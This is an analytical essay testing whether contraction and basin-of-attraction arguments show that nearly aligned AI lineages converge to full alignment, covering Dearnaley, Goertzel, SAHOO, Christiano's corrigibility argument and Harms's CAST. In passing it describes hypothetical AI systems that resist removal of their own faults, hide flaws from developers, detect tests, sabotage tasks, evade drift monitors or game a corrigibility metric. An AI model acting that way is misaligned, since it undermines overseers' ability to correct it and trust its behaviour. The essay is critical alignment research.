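Many economists still think the existence proof was worth having. Geanakoplos calls it "the touchstone proof in economics". A theory that makes predictions about equilibrium would be empty if its own conditions ruled one out, and the proof shows which assumptions are enough to guarantee that one exists. The economics blog Uneasy Money uses the proof against Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent, who, by its account, thought it made no sense to say that an economy might be out of equilibrium. If they were right, the blog argues, Arrow and Debreu would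 have had little reason to put so much effort into proving that an equilibrium exists. It adds that Arrow acknowledged in 1959 that the theory did not explain how prices behave outside equilibrium.

### A limiting goal called U*

Roger Dearnaley's *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024) argues that a nearly aligned AI would move to full alignment on its own. The AI must understand that fallible people built its goals, so those goals could be wrong; that these people would want its goals to match theirs; and that this match is the correct design for something they constructed, so any mismatch is a flaw. It must also be unselfish enough to do what people want when it wants something else. An AI that meets these conditions should look for its remaining errors and help correct them, so Dearnaley concludes that "full alignment is convergent".

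His follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, expands the argument to 23 steps. *U* is the AI's present way of ranking outcomes, and *U′* is a proposed replacement. *U\** is the ideal, which would produce the decisions the AI's creators would make if they were more capable. Dearnaley defines it by imagining versions of the AI and its creators with the same purpose but increasing knowledge and computing power, and asking where their decisions settle.

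An ordinary agent would use *U* to judge whether to adopt *U′*, and Dearnaley notes that it would therefore reject the change for any self-consistent *U*. Every such *U* is a fixed point of this procedure, however bad it is, just as every state is a fixed point of perfect copying. His argument depends on the AI recognizing that this test is uninformative and looking instead for evidence about whether *U* or *U′* is closer to *U\**.

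Whether an AI would do this depends on the values it already has. Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and lead it to manipulate the learning process. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to several possible sets of values, but an AI whose values merely resemble its creators' need not work that way. Dearnaley accepts that the AI must already care about what people want. The main question is whether training can reliably produce that concern, since an AI can understand that its makers intended something else and still not care.

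**Existence.** *U\** exists only if the decisions of ever more capable versions settle. Dearnaley says that they might not. In a later post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he raises the same doubt about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He thinks it is very hard to be sure whether that process converges or has a unique limit.

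**Uniqueness.** The 23 steps leave open whose wishes count, so they may not lead to the single goal that a single symbol suggests. Dearnaley considers groups ranging from a tribe of 50 to 100 people to the whole of humanity, and different groups could have different ideals. He also describes other states in which an AI could come to rest. One, which he calls unstable, is on the border of the basin, between selflessness and strong self-interest, where the force of the argument exactly balances the AI's wish to keep its own goals. In another, a revised AI would be stuck because it no longer sees any need for revision, and he warns the AI to avoid such an update.

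Dearnaley requires that repeated updates make net progress towards full alignment and don't leave the basin before they converge. These conditions are most of what an argument for convergence has to establish. The four beliefs might give an AI a reason to attempt the updates, but success also depends on a research project he describes as large and challenging.

*U\** is good because it is defined as whatever the creators would endorse if they were more capable. The hard question is then whether anything fits that definition.

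Dearnaley also tried to judge whether an existing model was in the basin. In the first post, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how an AI should treat mistakes in its own goals, and its answers suggested to him that it was "already inside the basin". In the follow-up, after testing it on particular steps, he revised this estimate, to his credit, and judged that it was close but "might not be quite in it". But both tests measured whether GPT-4 could state the argument, not whether its dispositions would change in the right direction if it helped to revise them. Nobody had defined the basin boundary he was judging it against, either.

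### Whether a direction of improvement is enough

A commenter on the follow-up asked what the AI would do if it gave up the idea of a perfect *U\**. Dearnaley replied that it needs only a clear local direction of improvement, leading to a smaller and better region of possible goals. If there are two slightly different ideals, the AI can move closer to both at once while it is far from them. Once it gets near, the directions toward them differ, and someone has to decide which ideal to pursue or judge them equally good.

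This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that a missing *U\** makes all talk of progress meaningless. A traveller 100 kilometres south of two towns can usefully head north without having chosen a town. If the towns are 20 kilometres apart, she can get within 10 kilometres of each, but no place is closer than that to both. In general, the remaining error is at least half the distance between the ideals. The reply therefore works well only if the ideals are close together compared with the AI's initial error. Nobody has measured either distance. Dearnaley has defended the claim that an AI could become better aligned for a while, which is weaker than "full alignment is convergent".

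Steady improvement can level off far from the goal. In the earlier example, the lineage's error started at 10 and fell in every generation but never went below 5.

Local comparisons can also lead in a circle. Imagine three versions of a model, scored from 1 to 3 on three qualities:

| Version | Honesty | Helpfulness | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

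Suppose version B of a model is more helpful and cautious than version A, C is more honest and cautious than B, and A is more honest and helpful than C. If developers switch whenever another version is better on most of these three qualities, they will go from A to B to C and back to A, and count each change as an improvement. The prices in Scarf's example cycle in a similar way, even though each price rises when its own market has excess demand and falls when it has excess supply.

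Dearnaley's partial answer is to compare *U* and *U′* by how close each comes to *U\** on a sample of likely decisions, weighted by importance and frequency. If the weights stay fixed, every version gets a single score, so the comparisons can't form a circle. But judging which decisions are important depends on values. If each new model sets the weights for the next comparison, the standard changes and circles become possible again. And if there is no *U\**, the comparison needs some other standard to measure closeness against.

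In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley suggests taking the standard from evolved human moral intuitions. He says that these rank only some outcomes against each other, so many sets of goals are compatible with them. An AI that keeps revising its goals until no alternative is clearly better could then stop at any of many such sets. Dearnaley regards this as freedom for designers. That is fair if all of the sets are acceptable, but it gives up the idea that every nearly aligned AI converges on one goal.

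The ideal may also move. AI systems that advise people and work alongside them will influence what those people want, much as trading before prices settle changes what people own. Two lineages that start with identical goals could then help shape different human wishes, and each could end up well aligned with the wishes it helped shape.

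## Contraction: what the theorem needs and two attempts to use it

Two lineages that start with different values will end up with the same ones only if something draws them together. Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem gives conditions under which this happens from every starting point and bounds how long it takes. The theorem therefore appeals to anyone who hopes to show that errors in values shrink.

### Banach's theorem

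The theorem has four conditions:

1. The state space is complete. Roughly, it has no gaps: if the states in a sequence crowd ever closer together, they approach a limit that is itself a state in the space.
2. One distance applies to all states and all generations.
3. The rule turns every state in the space into another state in the space, or leaves it where it is.
4. The rule is a contraction under that distance, with a single factor *k* below 1 for all pairs of states.

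If all four hold, the rule has exactly one fixed point, and every lineage approaches it.

The proof is short. Let a lineage start anywhere, and let *s* be the distance between the first model and the second. Applying the rule to both of them gives the second model and the third, so the next step is at most *ks*. The one after that is at most *k*²*s*, and so on. All the steps together come to no more than

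s + ks + k²s + … = s/(1 − k)

The distances between successive models in the lineage therefore add up to a finite total. This means that later models get arbitrarily close to one another, and because the space is complete, the lineage converges to a limit. Models close to the limit have successors close to the limit's own successor. Those successors also approach the limit, so the limit is its own successor, which makes it a fixed point. There can't be two fixed points, because the rule would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

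The same sum limits how far away the end point can be. In the earlier example with *k* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, the error first falls from 10 to 9, a step of 1. The end point is therefore at most 1/0.2 = 5 away from 10, and here it is exactly 5 away. With *k* = 0.99, a first step of 1 would mean the end point could be up to 100 away. A lineage that barely changes from one generation to the next may therefore still be far from its end point, and we can't tell whether it is without knowing *k*.

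Weakening one of the theorem's conditions even slightly can make its conclusion false. Suppose errors of 1 or more follow the rule e(next) = e + 1/e. This brings any two models closer together, so errors of 1 and 2 become 2 and 2.5. But the gap shrinks by a smaller fraction when the errors are larger, so no single *k* below 1 works for every pair. A lineage that starts with an error of 1 goes to 2, 2.5 and 2.9, passes 14 within a hundred generations and keeps growing without limit.

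A team can easily overlook the third condition when it has studied only some of the possible states. Suppose it tests models with errors from 0 to 10 and finds that e(next) = 0.8e + 3. The distance between any two errors shrinks by a fifth, but a model with an error of 10 has a successor with an error of 11, which is outside the tested range. The formula puts the fixed point at 15, where the team hasn't checked that it holds.

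Zhelinski (2026), in *On Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Fixed Point Convergence*, worked out exactly how far the condition on pairs can be relaxed. In a complete space, every sequence converges to the same fixed point if and only if any two different states eventually come closer by the factor *k* and each sequence meets a similar requirement on how it approaches its own later states. The number of generations this takes can differ from pair to pair. So anyone who says that all lineages have the same destination is making a claim about pairs of lineages with different starting points, whether or not they have examined any.

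### Why the distance carries the weight

Banach's theorem applies with any metric under which the space is complete. Bessaga (1959), in *On the converse of Banach "fixed-point principle"*, showed how permissive this is. *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces* (2015), a survey, sets out his result. Suppose that a rule has exactly one fixed point and that no other point returns to itself after any number of applications. Then, for any contraction factor between 0 and 1, there is a metric under which the space is complete and the rule contracts by that factor.

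The condition on repeated application excludes cycles. In an earlier example, overcorrecting developers follow the rule s(next) = 10 − s. This rule has one fixed point, at 5, but applying it twice leaves every state unchanged, so it is not a contraction under any choice of distance.

Bessaga's result covers even some rules that diverge in the ordinary sense. For example, if a lineage's errors grow by a tenth in each generation, then e(next) = 1.1e, and the only fixed point is zero. We can define the distance between a model with error *e* and a model with no error as 1/e, and the distance between two imperfect models with different errors as the sum of their distances from zero. This distance meets all the requirements, and under it the rule is a contraction with k = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After twenty generations, an initial error of 1 has grown to 6.7, while the lineage's distance from perfection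 has fallen from 1 to 0.15. Banach's theorem applies, but the convergence it guarantees is useless here because the errors keep growing.

Replacing 1/e with a higher power of 1/e makes *k* as small as one likes. *A short proof of the converse to the contraction principle* (2000) adds that, if no two states share a successor, one can choose the distance so that each generation multiplies it by exactly the chosen factor, as happens here. Calling a lineage a contraction without naming a distance therefore claims little more than that it has one fixed point and no cycles.

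The trouble with 1/e is that it treats a huge error as nearly perfect. A useful distance has to be small only when the error is small in the sense that people care about. If a distance passes this test, it can be informative even if someone found it by searching for one that works. Suppose each generation halves both flattery and concealment, but every unit of concealment in a model also adds two units of flattery to its successor. A lineage that starts with no flattery and one unit of concealment then develops as follows:

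| Generation | Flattery | Concealment | Total, equal weights | Total, concealment × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.625 | 2.75 |

The rule is not a contraction when both flaws are weighted equally, because the total error more than doubles at first. If concealment is weighted ten times as heavily as the other flaw, every distance shrinks by at least 30% per generation. This is evidence of convergence, because the weighted total can't approach zero unless both flaws do. Mathematicians often choose a distance this way to bound how quickly a procedure converges.

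But they know the rule exactly. A team that has only measurements can try dozens of distances and report whichever one shrank, and some usually will shrink by chance. The team needs to choose the distance before looking at the results, or test it on new lineages afterwards.

It's also unclear what to measure. A successor model often has a different size or design, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually can't be compared with its predecessor's. Even when they can, rearranging the parts of a network can change every weight without changing its behaviour.

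Comparing models' answers to a fixed set of test questions is more practical. But the distance between two models that give the same answers is then zero, even if they behave differently elsewhere. One can treat them as the same state, but then any theorem applies only to test answers, and a model that detects tests could give the expected answers.

A third possibility is to use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of outputs. It is a metric and is mathematically convenient, but it doesn't account for how much a difference matters. Two models that are identical except that one sabotages one task in a thousand are 0.001 apart, while two that differ only because one always opens with a greeting and the other never does are 1 apart, the maximum. One could weight outputs by how much harm they do, but somebody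 would have to judge the harm and keep the same weights for the whole lineage.

### A contraction that somebody proved

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) contains a sound application, in a proof about generative models that are retrained repeatedly. In each round, the model produces *K* candidate outputs, and a person picks one, usually one they rate highly. People's tastes differ. The next model learns from a mixture in which a share α comes from a fixed reference, such as real data or the original model's outputs, and the rest comes from the outputs people picked.

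The state here is the probability of every possible output, the update rule is an explicit formula, and the distance is total variation. Zhao and colleagues proved that one round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

K(1 − α)

The factor *K* appears because selection can amplify differences. Suppose we draw *K* candidates from each of two models, paired so that they match as often as possible. Each pair differs with probability equal to the distance between the models, so the probability that the two sets differ anywhere is at most *K* times that distance. The factor 1 − α appears because the reference is the same for both models and cancels when we take their difference, just as *b* did in the simple rule.

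The process is therefore a contraction if α is greater than (K − 1)/K. With two candidates, more than half of the training data must come from the reference; with four, more than 75%; and with ten, more than 90%. If K = 4 and α = 0.8, for example, the contraction factor is 0.8.

Above this threshold, the output probabilities converge to a single distribution, whatever the first model. This limit depends on the reference, on α and on how people choose, and there is no explicit formula for it. Since a share α of the limit is the reference itself, the two can't be far apart. With α = 0.8, they differ by at most 0.2. If the reference is the first model's own output, the average rating, suitably transformed, also rises in every round. Whether that is good depends on what the raters like. If they like flattery, the limit contains more flattery than the reference does.

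The lineages draw together because of a large supply of data that no model in them can change, so the theorem doesn't show that models correct their successors' errors. If each model also wrote the reference data for the next one, the reference would no longer cancel, and the proof would fail.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that without the reference, the process still converges to the highest-rated outputs among those the first model had some chance of producing. But a slight change in the ratings can then change the result completely. If two answers have almost equal ratings, the one slightly ahead eventually takes over, so a small shift in taste that reverses their order changes which one takes over.

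The argument based on total variation doesn't work with an unlimited pool of candidates, so Zhao and colleagues used the Hilbert projective metric instead, which compares the ratios of two models' probabilities. They chose it because it suits the mathematics, but it passes the test that 1/e fails, because whenever two models approach each other in the Hilbert metric, they also approach each other in total variation.

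They proved all this for idealised models that have unlimited data and reproduce their training mixture exactly, and they didn't train any real models. They left open whether the process converges for a finite number of candidates and an α between zero and the threshold. They also didn't claim to have measured values. Within those limits, each of the theorem's conditions has an explicit counterpart that a reader can check.

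### Goals that change less and less

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Ben Goertzel (2024) tries to apply Banach's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems that rewrite themselves. He asks how such a system could keep its goals stable while remaining free to improve. He doubts that fixed rules or unchangeable components would work, because the system's adaptable parts would find ways around them. Instead he proposes a metagoal, a goal about how the system's other goals may change.

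Write G(t) for the system's goals at time *t* and *N* for a fixed interval. The metagoal is to revise the goals so that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

for some *c* below 1. Each change in the goals must be smaller than the last by at least a constant factor.

This looks very much like a contraction, and Goertzel argues that it produces one. He considers two systems, *x* and *y*, that start with different goals. He reasons that since the metagoal keeps reducing the divergence between goals, the expected distance between the two systems also shrinks by a factor of *c*. He infers that the system approaches the same stable pattern of goals and behaviour from any starting point.

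The inference fails because the word "divergence" has changed its meaning. The metagoal limits the distance between one system's goals now and the same system's goals a moment ago. It doesn't mention the distance between two systems. A rule with two numbers is enough to show the difference:

(u, v) → (u/2, v)

Let *u* be how much a system overvalues speed and *v* how willing it is to mislead its reviewers. One system starts at (8, 0) and another at (8, 6). In both, *u* goes from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, while *v* stays constant. Each change is half the previous one, so both systems satisfy the metagoal with, say, c = 0.6. Yet they stay exactly 6 apart, and the second never becomes less willing to mislead. Every state with *u* = 0 is a fixed point, whatever *v* is.

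Mathematicians have a separate name for rules whose steps shrink in this way, graphic contractions, and a separate theorem about them, which Petruşel and Rus proved. As Popescu (2023), in *Fixed-point results for convex orbital operators*, presents it, every sequence converges to a fixed point, but which one can depend on where the sequence started. The theorem needs a complete space and a "closed graph", meaning roughly that the rule can't jump at the limit. An example in *Perimetric Contractions and Their Iterates in Complete b-Metric Spaces* (Abbas, Negash and Bogale, 2026) makes the difference from Banach's theorem especially clear. A rule that never changes anything is a graphic contraction, since every step has length zero. A lineage that copied terrible values perfectly would therefore qualify. (Goertzel's strict inequality excludes it only on a technicality, because zero is not less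 than zero.)

Abbas and colleagues also study rules that shrink the perimeter of every triangle formed by three states. Such a rule can have two fixed points, even though the condition sounds almost the same as Banach's.

The metagoal still supports a useful bound. The sum in Banach's proof uses only the lengths of successive steps, so it works here too, and a system whose first change is *s* can never end up more than s/(1 − c) from where it started. If the initial goals are good and the first revision is small, this is most of what a developer could want. But if the initial goals contain errors, the same bound limits how far the system can move to correct them. Showing that errors shrink would require comparing systems with different starting points.

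Chance events weaken even the guarantee that goals stay close to where they started. Goertzel expects them to keep disturbing the goals, so that changes settle at a small, steady size instead of vanishing. He compares the system to a randomly knocked damped oscillator, such as a weight hanging on a spring in thick oil. The spring keeps the weight near its resting place, while the oil only slows it. The metagoal corresponds only to the oil, because it limits how fast the goals change but never pulls them back to where they were. If every generation adds a random change of size 1 to *v* and nothing reverses it, after a hundred generations *v* will typically be about 10 from its initial value.

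A more ambitious version also lets the system revise the distance, on the grounds that a smarter system will find better ways to judge how similar two goals are. Goertzel requires these revisions to shrink as well. But with a badly chosen distance, shrinking steps don't show that the goal is settling. Suppose a goal's position is a number *x*, and the distance between *x* and *y* is the difference between 2⁻ˣ and 2⁻ʸ. A goal that moves from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 then takes steps of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The steps halve each time, though the goal moves a full unit in every generation and never stops. The completeness condition excludes this case, because the space contains no state that the goal converges to, but a system that designs its own distance would have to make sure the condition holds.

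To deal with the changing distance, Goertzel introduces a fixed "super-metric" covering goals, metagoals and distances together. He suggests that the system's conditions, translated into this super-metric, again give a contraction. This requires a proof that steps which shrink under the changing distance also shrink under the fixed one, but he doesn't give that proof or construct the super-metric.

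In the abstract, he describes the proofs as "roughly sketched but not given with anywhere near full rigor", and he says he is looking for ways to nudge a system in a good direction, not for guarantees. He also lists seven reasons why the argument might fail in a particular case: the metagoal might be too weak, it might lose its influence over time, the environment might be too noisy, rare disasters might undo the progress, the rule might have sudden jumps, the distance might leave out something important, and there might be several stable sets of goals.

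The last two come close to the problem with (u/2, v), but Goertzel presents them as real-world complications that could undermine an otherwise plausible argument. The two-number rule has no noise, the system obeys the metagoal perfectly, and the distance includes both numbers, but the systems still don't converge on the same goals.

With a second kind of metagoal in the same work, the system aims for steady change instead of stability. It tries to bring the variability of its goals closer and closer to a target. If it succeeds, the pace of change converges, but the goals themselves may "evolve radically and unpredictably".

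One could repair the two-number rule by adding a fixed target *r* for the second number:

(u, v) → (u/2, 0.8v + 0.2r)

This is a contraction with a factor of 0.8, and every system converges to *v* = *r*. Here *r* plays the same role as the fixed reference data for retrained models. The guarantee depends on *r* being right and on the system being unable to change it, and Goertzel gives reasons to doubt that anything can be protected from a system that rewrites itself.

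### A drift formula and its own figures

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) offers a formula for convergence and an experiment. SAHOO is a framework for monitoring a model that repeatedly improves its own work. The experiment tested it on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight language model, using 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and answering questions truthfully. The model answered each task, the framework scored the answer and turned its faults into a new prompt, and the model tried again, up to 20 times.

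Average quality rose from 0.680 to 0.768 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers never broke the explicit constraints in the programming or mathematics tasks, but they broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks. More than half of those violations were fabrications.

Sahoo and colleagues call the result of each cycle an improved model, but the procedure changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed. The experiment therefore tests repeated revision of an answer. No model in it produces or trains a successor, so the experiment can't show what a successor would inherit.

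They measure drift with a "Goal Drift Index", which compares later answers with the first one. It has four parts:

| Part | Weight | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | 0.38 | Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning |
| Distributional | 0.29 | The spread of embeddings over recent answers |
| Structural | 0.21 | Length, number of lines, code blocks, lists and similar features |
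| Lexical | 0.12 | How often each word or word fragment occurs |

Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using examples that people had labelled for drift. But the index measures how much the text has changed, which is a poor stand-in for goals. An answer that doubles in length gets the maximum score for length, even if the extra lines fix a bug. A false answer could get a low score if it resembled the original in topic, style and length.

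The contraction appears in an appendix. Sahoo and colleagues write Δ for drift and μ for the average gain in quality per cycle, and assume that expected drift follows

Δ(next) ≈ LΔ + Lμ

They say that a system is in a "contractive regime" if L is below 1, and that drift then settles at Lμ/(1 − L). This is again the simple rule for errors, with k = L and b = Lμ, and the algebra is correct.

L stands for three different things. First it limits how much the drift index can change when the answers change, and then it limits how much drift can change for a given change in quality. In the formula above, it is the share of existing drift that carries over into the next cycle. The appendix doesn't show that these are equal, and Sahoo and colleagues don't estimate any of them.

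The first two meanings of L also depend on the units. Scoring quality from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would make the second L a hundred times smaller, so a system could enter the contractive regime without any change in its behaviour. The second meaning also doesn't lead to the formula. If a gain of μ can add at most Lμ to the drift, then the next drift is at most Δ + Lμ. In the simple rule, this means k is 1, so drift could keep growing. Sahoo and colleagues derive a limit like this, which rises in proportion to the number of cycles, shortly before they introduce the contractive regime.

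Their published averages allow a rough check of the formula. The following calculation is not theirs. Quality rose by 0.088, and tasks took 8.8 cycles on average to converge, which gives a gain of about 0.01 per cycle. Average drift was 0.335. For drift to settle there, L would have to be 0.335/0.345, or about 0.97. With that value, drift would take about 24 cycles to cover half of its remaining distance to the final level. After five cycles it would still be below 0.05. But according to Sahoo and colleagues, drift stabilises within three to five cycles. A smaller L gives the right speed but the wrong level:

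| | Final drift | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula with L = 0.97 | about 0.335 | half of the remaining distance every 24 cycles |
| Formula with L = 0.55 | 0.012 | 95% of the distance in 5 cycles |
| Reported in the experiment | 0.335 | stable by cycles 3 to 5 |

The mismatch doesn't depend much on how one calculates the gain. The halving time would still be about 8 cycles if the whole improvement came in the first three, and about 53 if it was spread over all 20.

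The second meaning of L doesn't support contraction either. If drift goes from zero to 0.335 while quality rises steadily by 0.088, L is at least 3.8, and contraction requires it to be below 1. Quality may have gone up and down along the way, which would lower this bound, but the total movement in quality would have to be almost four times the net gain to bring it below 1.

A rule with separate values for *k* and *b* could match both the level and the speed. With k = 0.55 and b = 0.15, for example, drift quickly approaches 0.33. But fitting two numbers to two averages doesn't test the rule, and estimating *k* would require repeated measurements from different starting errors. Using separate values would also break the link between drift and gains in quality that the formula was meant to explain.

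It is unclear whether drift settled. Sahoo and colleagues report an average upward slope of 0.0509 in the index, although the trend was flat or downward in 121 of the 189 tasks. They also give two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. Both appear alongside a count of 173 out of 189, which matches 91.5%.

The framework may still be useful as a monitor. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it needs recalibration for new kinds of tasks, that a system designed to evade detection might succeed, and that the framework is "necessary but insufficient". They also point out that the index measures distance from the initial model's behaviour, so if that model was already misaligned, low drift means that it stayed misaligned.

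## Basins of attraction around corrigibility and human values

Claiming that good values have a basin of attraction is weaker than claiming a contraction, because it concerns only lineages that start close enough to those values. People who believe in such a basin usually rely on Christiano's argument about corrigible AI systems.

### Christiano's argument in five steps

The AI in *Corrigibility* tries to do what its overseer would approve of in the short term. Christiano reasons from there roughly as follows:

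1. The AI knows its overseer's preferences only approximately.
2. It can still tell that the overseer would want this approximation to improve.
3. Because it cares about what the overseer wants, it tries to build a successor with a better approximation.
4. It succeeds.
5. The successor is corrigible too, so the process repeats.

Step 2 is convincing because it requires little knowledge. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button and don't want it to lie to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such predictions seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than inventing the plan, and that smarter systems should be better at judging this.

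Step 3 depends on why the AI accepts correction. An AI might have long-term values of its own and accept correction only because it serves those values. Christiano thinks even a slight difference between those values and the overseer's would then make the AI and the overseer adversaries. His argument therefore covers only systems that care directly about the overseer's preferences.

He says little about step 4, though wanting a better successor doesn't guarantee getting one. In the earlier example with k = 0.95 and b = 1, each model removes 5% of the error it inherits, but training adds more than that, so the error still rises from 10 towards 20.

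Christiano wanted corrigibility to have a basin of attraction because he hoped to build powerful AI systems by combining weaker ones, and he expected their values to drift along the way. If corrigibility has such a basin, the combined system will keep correcting the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility. Developers could then guard against a limited number of separate failures instead of worrying about every slight error.

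He acknowledged that some seemingly small changes would surely push an AI off the path, and wrote that developers therefore have to design systems whose likely successors stay in the ravine-like part of the landscape. He also accepted that corrigibility learned through training can be unreliable, which is a problem for step 5.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms developed a related proposal in *0. CAST* (2024), the overview of a series of posts (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"). Harms disagrees with Christiano that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will make it corrigible, and thinks developers should aim for corrigibility alone. Almost every other goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself from change. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips will expect to make fewer of them if somebody gives it a different goal. Corrigibility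 doesn't create this motive, so Harms expects an almost corrigible AI to help its developers make it fully corrigible.

Christiano emphasised the AI's own efforts to design a better successor. In Harms's version, the developers do much of the correcting, and the AI lets them or helps. How fast errors shrink then depends on how good the developers are at finding them.

Harms also described an opposing force. An AI learning to be competent may pick up general habits, such as protecting itself from interference, that work against corrigibility. He wrote that it was "unclear" to him which force would be stronger.

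In November 2025 Harms identified serious flaws in CAST, and he has added notes to the original posts. One flaw was in his formula for corrigibility, which measured how much better things go for people when their actions express their values than in a baseline case. An AI could raise its score by making the baseline worse. Harms realised that it could do this by ruining the world whenever people acted on their actual values, which they nearly always do. None of the researchers who read his work seem to have noticed. Still, he had written down a formula that somebody could check, which nobody had done for the basin.

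His objection to the basin is about distance. Two AI systems can be about equally corrigible even if no small change to the parameters would turn one into the other, so whether they count as close can depend on which measure is used. Suppose neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. A very good network would behave almost as well as a perfectly corrigible system, but developers would need to build an almost entirely new kind of system to close the remaining gap. A change that large could also take the lineage out of the basin.

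Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than the alternatives. One reviewer of the series agreed that the metaphor is imperfect and wrote that an ideal one would portray "a somewhat weaker and less reliable advantage", but still considered that advantage important.

### What follows only from the word "basin"

Both arguments make sense without dynamical-systems vocabulary. An AI that cares about what its overseer wants has a reason to reveal its faults and let people fix them, so developers who build one have a better chance of recovering from their mistakes. For example, if an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, its developers can politely ask it to become one that follows all instructions.

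Calling this a basin implies that the pull towards correction is stronger than everything that pushes the other way, and that it stays stronger in later generations. It also implies that every lineage starting within some region ends up in an acceptable state, whatever its initial faults. Christiano's conclusion that developers only need to get close enough depends on these claims, but the AI's reason to help doesn't establish them.

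The word "basin" also makes it easy to confuse staying corrigible with becoming corrigible. If every model copies its values perfectly to its successor, a fully corrigible AI's successors will all be fully corrigible, but a partly corrigible AI's successors will never become more corrigible.

### When the update rule changes

Whether a state lies in a basin depends on the update rule, and the standard definition assumes the rule is the same in every generation. In a real lineage, later models are usually more capable, which affects how well they can find or hide their own faults.

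An earlier example had a basin with an edge at 20. The rule multiplied errors below the edge by 0.8 and other errors by 1.1, and then added 1. Suppose now that the edge falls by 3 in each generation, because more capable models can hide smaller faults from their developers. A lineage that starts with an error of 15 develops as follows:

| Generation | Edge | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
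| 2 | 17 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 11 | 10.12 |
| 5 | 8 | 9.10 |
| 6 | 5 | 11.01 |

The lineage's error starts well below the edge and falls four times in a row. The edge passes the lineage in the fifth generation, but a team that watched only the error would see nothing wrong until the sixth. If capability instead mainly helped models find their own faults, the edge would move outwards, and the basin could include lineages that started outside it.

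Making capability part of the state restores a single rule, and the basin becomes a region of combinations of values and capability. But if capability keeps rising, the lineage of models never reaches a fixed point, so anyone defending the basin claim has to show that errors stay small as capability grows. Tests on current models cover only a small part of that region.

The rule also changes as AI systems take over some of the training. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude autonomously trained models to do better on public benchmarks for alignment failures such as deception and flattery. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is some evidence for step 4 of Christiano's argument, at least for faults that a benchmark can measure. But if developers adopt a method that Claude found, Claude's values may have influenced how they train the next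 model. A flaw in one model could then affect how later models look for flaws.

### How broad is "broad"?

A basin can only be broad relative to some measure of size, and everyday intuitions about size are unreliable when values can vary in many ways. Suppose a model's values can go wrong in 100 independent directions, and the basin covers 95% of the possible range in each. It covers 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the space, or about 0.6%. With 10 directions it would cover about 60%, and with 1,000, less than one part in 10²².

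This calculation gives every combination of values equal weight, but training doesn't pick values at random. If the chance of going too far is one in 10,000 for each of the 100 directions, training produces a model inside the basin 99% of the time. So the relevant breadth is the probability that training lands in the basin, which depends on the training method as well as the basin. Christiano's advice about likely successors fits this reading. The probability also has to be high in every generation. A lineage with a 1% chance of leaving the basin in each generation has about a 60% chance of still being inside it after 50 generations.

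The alignment researcher Abram Demski, commenting on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, thought the basin was thin in some directions and thick in others. If he is right, developers learn very little from its average width. They need to know whether their training tends to make errors in the thin directions.

The directions of drift may not be independent, either. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the more ways an AI can drift, the less likely it is to detect and correct all of them. Rohin Shah replied that a single reason can cover any number of cases. One proof can show that 1 + 1 is not 3, 4, 5 or any larger number. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but glasses mostly survive because people choose how to handle them. An AI that understands corrigibility and wants to stay corrigible might correct drift in every direction for that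 one reason.

Shah's reply shows why the 0.6% figure isn't an estimate for real models. If the AI's self-correction worked or failed in all 100 directions together, the basin would cover 95% of the space. Byrnes agreed that one good argument could deal with every case, but he didn't think anyone had found one.

### Faults that an AI would defend

To show what could go wrong, Byrnes imagined a corrigible AI that learns to share its overseer's attitudes. It discovers how much she loves her best friend and starts to care about the friend too. It then decides to keep obeying the overseer unless she tries to harm the friend. At that point it is no longer corrigible, though its behaviour may never show it. Byrnes admitted that this was a made-up story about an AI that thinks like a person, and said he used it because the argument for the basin seemed to rest on the same kind of story.

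He gave a similar example that is relevant to where the basin ends. An AI does whatever its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will almost never come up, so one might call the AI more than 99.9% corrigible, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. The AI that obeys only polite requests misbehaves far more often, yet people can correct it with one polite request.

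The edge of the basin therefore depends on whether the AI has a reason to defend its faults, as well as on how much it misbehaves. Shah explained the basin by saying that an AI built on a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach 100%. Byrnes answered that it would be very useful to find a meaning of "95% corrigible" that makes this true. Defining an AI as close enough only if it accepts repair would make the claim true by definition, but wouldn't help developers judge a particular model.

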